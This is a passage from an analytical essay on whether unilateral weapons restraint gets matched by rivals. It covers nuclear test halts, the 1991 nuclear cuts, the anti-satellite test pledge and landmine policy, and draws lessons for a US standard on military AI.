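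Other countries could check most of this from abroad, because seismometers can detect large underground explosions at long distances. In 1986 Gorbachev also let a private American group place seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

The Reagan administration had several reasons to refuse:

- Officials remembered Khrushchev's sudden return to testing in 1961 and, as the diplomat Jack Matlock recalled, were determined "never to be taken in again".
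- The United States was halfway through modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed.
- Reagan believed that the Soviet Union had already finished its tests, so that a mutual halt would stop the Americans from catching up.
- Some officials thought the real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence.

The last suspicion had some basis. A Soviet briefing paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons. The paper doesn't prove that Gorbachev was insincere, because a government can want both less danger and a military advantage.

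Reagan made a counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. The two sides visited each other's test sites in January 1988, ran a joint verification experiment later that year, and in 1990 ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of explosions. Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's halt helped to revive the subject. Tong Zhao, who contributed to the annex of their study, praises Reagan for raising the practical obstacles instead of dismissing the idea. Zhao's account is generous, since Reagan privately regarded the halt as propaganda, but the work on verification was real.

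The United States mostly ignored the Soviet pause in testing. It may have gained something by testing for 19 months while the Soviet Union did not, but it would probably have carried out the same tests anyway, and there is little evidence that the pause gave it a lasting advantage.

### Two presidents cut in turn

The clearest success began on 27 September 1991, when President George H.W. Bush announced in a televised speech that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use in battle. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush said he would do this whether or not Moscow responded, then listed steps he hoped it would take. These measures and later ones are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

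The replies came fast:

1. On 28 September, bomber crews at all 11 American strategic air bases moved their aircraft away from the alert areas. No American bomber was on alert that evening, for the first time in over 30 years, according to Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.
2. On 5 October, Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and nuclear mines, to remove tactical weapons from ships and to take his own bombers off alert. He also announced a one-year halt in nuclear tests.
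3. On 28 January 1992, Bush announced further cuts.
4. On 29 January, Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, announced more of his own.

Koch reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the country's largest reduction ever in so short a time. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the initiatives removed perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service.

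Both governments had strong reasons of their own to make cuts. A failed coup in August 1991 had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet warheads, and he also wanted to reduce spending. Moscow was running out of money, and one official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush was also taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

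Some Soviet officials still doubted that Bush was sincere, and Gorbachev's advisers had to win them over. The leadership also considered scrapping all its nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

Outsiders could see the bombers leave alert but couldn't count the warheads. The initiatives are not legally binding and include no inspections, so NTI considers compliance hard to establish. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some ground-launched warheads that it had promised to eliminate. Sokov and Potter report that the United States also stored many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, at the insistence of civilian officials at the Pentagon, and didn't decide to retire them until 2010. Bush had allowed for storage, so this didn't break his promise, but for nearly 20 years the United States could have returned those warheads to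 sea.

### From a Soviet halt to an American law

Gorbachev's one-year halt in nuclear testing, which Yeltsin extended, had more effect than his 1985 halt. It prompted members of Congress from both parties to propose a one-year halt in American testing. Bush reluctantly signed a version of their proposal on 2 October 1992, about a year after Gorbachev announced his. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since.

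The president had little to do with this match. Congress could act because the Cold War was over and many legislators already wanted a test ban. France and China kept testing until 1996, the year the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty to ban all nuclear explosions. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 179 countries have ratified the treaty but that it has never entered into force. The major nuclear powers have kept to their voluntary halts to testing instead.

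Those halts are now in doubt. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's instruction to prepare for tests a direct threat to the moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), published by the state broadcaster RT.

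Ending the halt on nuclear testing could hurt the United States more than keeping it. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45, so mutual restraint protects an American lead. China and Russia may see American proposals on military AI as protecting an American lead too.

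Even nuclear explosions can be hard to detect if they are small. A state can muffle one by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. American officials suspect China of testing in this way. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment to help the United States recognise such tests.

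### Destroying satellites

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to hit a satellite. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, urged other countries to follow because debris from these tests can threaten other satellites for decades.

The promise was unconditional but narrow. The United States could keep its anti-satellite missiles, test them without hitting anything and develop other ways to attack satellites. It gave up very little, because it had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008.

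A breach would be almost impossible to hide. Russia's anti-satellite test in November 2021 produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and seven people on the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. The Secure World Foundation (2026), a group that studies space policy, counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all such tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

In May 2022, Canada joined the US pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Thirty-seven countries besides the United States have now joined, but none of them had ever destroyed a satellite in such a test. The only countries that have are the United States, China, India and Russia, and the last three have not joined.

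The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to nine. According to SpaceNews (2023), China and Russia voted against it, and India was among the nine states that abstained. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) objected that the pledge didn't define the weapons or their testing and included no means of verification. The ministry wanted a binding treaty against placing weapons in space or using force against objects there.

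The objection about definitions is weak because, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* argues, a missile test that destroys something in orbit hardly needs defining. But Russia and China have a reason to resent the pledge, because it restricts a kind of test they have used and leaves out the orbital interceptors that the United States plans for its Golden Dome missile defence. In the Lowy Institute's reading, each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values. Zhao adds that Moscow and Beijing may resist a sensible measure more if Washington proposes it than if a third country does.

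No country appears to have destroyed a satellite in a missile test since the United States pledged in 2022 not to do so, but the pledge doesn't deserve much credit for this. China's only such test was in 2007, so it had already gone 15 years without another, and Russia's was five months before the pledge. Both countries may simply want to protect their own satellites from debris.

The competition has continued in areas that the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it has weapons in orbit, and Russia replied that there was still time to stop an arms race, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) reports that the Chinese weapon may be designed to hit satellites with a missile or projectile, and that the October test created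 no debris.

The pledge also has no legal force in the United States. Two resolutions in Congress that supported the UN vote lapsed, and no one there has since introduced a bill to make the pledge binding. In July 2026 an American delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, none of which mentioned the pledge. Congress did legislate restraint in 1985, when it barred American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from such tests, a rare case of a legislature writing reciprocity into law.

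### Landmine rules that change with the president

American policy on anti-personnel landmines has changed direction with almost every administration since the 1990s:

| Year | Administration | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Join the international ban by 2006, if the military could find suitable alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush | Drop that goal; stop using long-lasting mines after 2010, but keep mines that destroy or deactivate themselves |
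| 2014 | Obama | Stop producing anti-personnel mines, and use them only to defend South Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Restore the Obama limits |
| 2024 | Biden | Send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Reportedly cancel the Biden limits |

No administration made its limits depend on Russian or Chinese restraint, although Biden's 2024 decision to send mines to Ukraine was a response to Russia's invasion. Neither Russia nor China has joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and both would have found it difficult to respond to an American policy that might not survive the next election. American behaviour was much steadier than American policy. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, so foreign governments could have predicted its conduct better from what its army did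 than from its policy announcements.

The war in Ukraine is one of the stronger examples of a rival possibly exploiting restraint. Russia laid huge numbers of mines there, including anti-personnel mines, and they helped stop a Ukrainian offensive in 2023. Ukraine had joined the ban on anti-personnel mines and destroyed millions of its own. But Ukraine was keeping a treaty, not following a unilateral standard, and Russia's anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, did much of the damage. Restraint that a rival doesn't match can also lose support, even in countries the rival hasn't attacked. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

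### What the statistics add

Historians can argue about a single case for decades, so the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman looked for a pattern in thousands of ordinary dealings between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used event data, in which researchers score reported acts, such as threats, troop movements and trade deals, on a scale from conflict to cooperation.

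*U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991) sets out three explanations for how a great power behaves. It may follow bureaucratic routine and do roughly what it did last month, reciprocate what the others did to it, or forecast what the others will do and respond in advance (rational expectations). Goldstein and Freeman criticised earlier studies for errors in measurement and modelling, and for neglecting China.

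Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour from the recent past of all of them. Three countries make six series, because each acts towards two others. A simplified equation for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union would be:

*A*(this month) = *r* × *A*(last month) + *b* × *S*(last month) + everything else

*A* is how cooperative the United States is towards the Soviet Union, and *S* is how cooperative the Soviet Union is in return. The term *r* measures routine, and *b* measures reciprocity. If *b* is zero, Soviet gestures make no difference.

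Suppose that *r* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2 for both countries, and that the Soviet Union makes a conciliatory gesture worth 10 points. These numbers are invented:

| Months after the gesture | Soviet cooperation | American cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The American response is much smaller than the gesture and peaks only in the second month. An observer who checked after a week would conclude that the gesture had failed, but the American response eventually adds up to more than 16 points.

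Goldstein and Freeman's main finding in *Three-Way Street* was that the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated one another's actions between 1948 and 1989, and that this reciprocity produced cooperation. The result is encouraging, and it supports the laboratory work on GRIT, Osgood's strategy of small announced concessions, with evidence from real governments.

This evidence is less useful for judging a weapons standard. The data mix arms control with trade, visits and speeches, so a country could reciprocate with friendlier speeches while building whatever weapons it wanted. The data also cover only what became public, so they would count the Soviet signing of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 as cooperation but omit the secret programme that followed. Two governments may also become friendlier for another reason, such as a new leader or a shared enemy, and a statistical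 model can misclassify the change as one government responding to the other.

### Which cases were matched?

| Restraint | Conditional? | Could others see it? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Yes | Mostly | The US and Britain joined after seven months; Moscow broke the halt in 1961 |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | No | The destruction of stocks, in part | The Soviet Union signed a treaty, then secretly broke it |
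| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Partly | Mostly | The US tested more than 20 times |
| US nuclear cuts, 1991 | No, but with an invitation | Bombers, yes; warheads, hardly | The Soviet Union replied in eight days |
| Soviet test halt, October 1991 | No | Mostly | The US stopped a year later |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | No | Yes | Russia and China refused to join, but have carried out no destructive missile tests since |
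| US landmine limits, from 1998 | No | Use, yes; stockpiles, hardly | Russia and China stayed out of the ban |

The best predictor of whether a rival will match a state's restraint seems to be whether it already has its own reasons to stop. In 1991 the Soviet Union needed to save money and had proposed similar cuts, and in 1992 many members of Congress wanted a test ban. In 1985, by contrast, the United States wanted to test new warheads. Military AI only partly meets this condition. Every army has some reason to want drones that can tell a tank from a decoy, but the major powers are all trying to use more autonomy.

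Bidgood and Revill also emphasise the stage of weapons development. The 1991 cuts came after both sides had finished modernising, while the 1985 halt came during an American build-up. The timing is much worse for military AI. The technology is still changing quickly, the Pentagon has made speed its priority, and a Chinese commentator has attributed China's refusal to sign the 2026 summit document partly to its need to catch up.

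Good relations also helped. By September 1991 Bush and Gorbachev knew each other well and had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, whereas in 1985 Gorbachev was almost unknown in Washington. Relations between the United States and its two main rivals are now closer to those of 1985, or worse. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions suggests that rivals can still agree on a narrow point when both already want the same thing.

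Visibility doesn't explain why rivals matched restraint in some cases and not in others. Washington could see the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 quite well and ignored it, while Moscow matched American cuts that it couldn't verify. Visibility matters more to whether a rival keeps a promise of restraint. Laboratories can hide biological weapons work among legitimate research, and the Soviet Union did so for two decades. Military AI testing is also harder to observe than a nuclear explosion, because most of the evidence is in software and test records.

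Christopher Park, writing in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks that greater openness in biology may not increase confidence, because the same work can serve defence or attack. He suggests that governments share their military doctrine, training and oversight procedures instead of trying to prove that no weapon exists. The Pentagon could similarly describe how its senior reviews work, though a general description is easy to fake.

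How hard a step is to reverse matters less consistently. Bush and Nixon both destroyed weapons that would have taken years to replace, and both got some response. The landmine limits were easy to cancel, and successive presidents did cancel them. But the American test halt has lasted 34 years, even though a president could try to end it. The directive on autonomous weapons is easy to reverse, because a deputy secretary can replace it with a signature.

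The size of the sacrifice is an even less reliable guide. Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice, but in their most successful case, the 1991 cuts, the United States gave up weapons it no longer much wanted. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and European allies were pressing for withdrawals. The anti-satellite pledge also required little sacrifice, and Russia and China didn't match it. Perhaps the 1991 cuts impressed Moscow because they were large and quick.

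Private consultation is the easiest condition to meet. Bidgood and Revill note that American officials dismissed Gorbachev's 1985 letter partly because he announced the same thing publicly the next day. But Bush gave Moscow even less notice in 1991. His envoy briefed Gorbachev in the morning, Bush telephoned later that day, and he made his announcement on television that evening. The personal call may have helped, but the length of the warning can't explain why the two governments responded differently. American officials could easily call Beijing before they publish the next version of the directive, but the call alone is unlikely to achieve much.

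### A small, hand-picked sample

Seven cases are too few to establish any of these conditions. On a fairly generous count, rivals matched three of them, at least for a time. Even if the seven were a random sample of all such attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of matching would run from about 10 to 82 per cent. They are not a random sample, because historians remember dramatic successes and betrayals better than a safety rule that no rival noticed.

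The cases also influenced one another. Reagan's officials distrusted the 1985 halt because of what had happened in 1961, and the American halt of 1992 grew out of Gorbachev's reply to Bush. Five of the seven cases date from the Cold War and involve the same two superpowers, whereas an American standard for military AI now has to influence both China and Russia.

A different choice of cases could change the impression. India and Pakistan would add a success, since both have refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without a treaty, despite repeated crises. In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles until American ones appeared in the same region. The United States, which accused Russia of having already deployed such a missile, showed no interest in discussing the promise until early 2022, and Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor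 to the annex, argues that the promise still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but acknowledges that Russia may simply have lacked the factories to build more missiles sooner.
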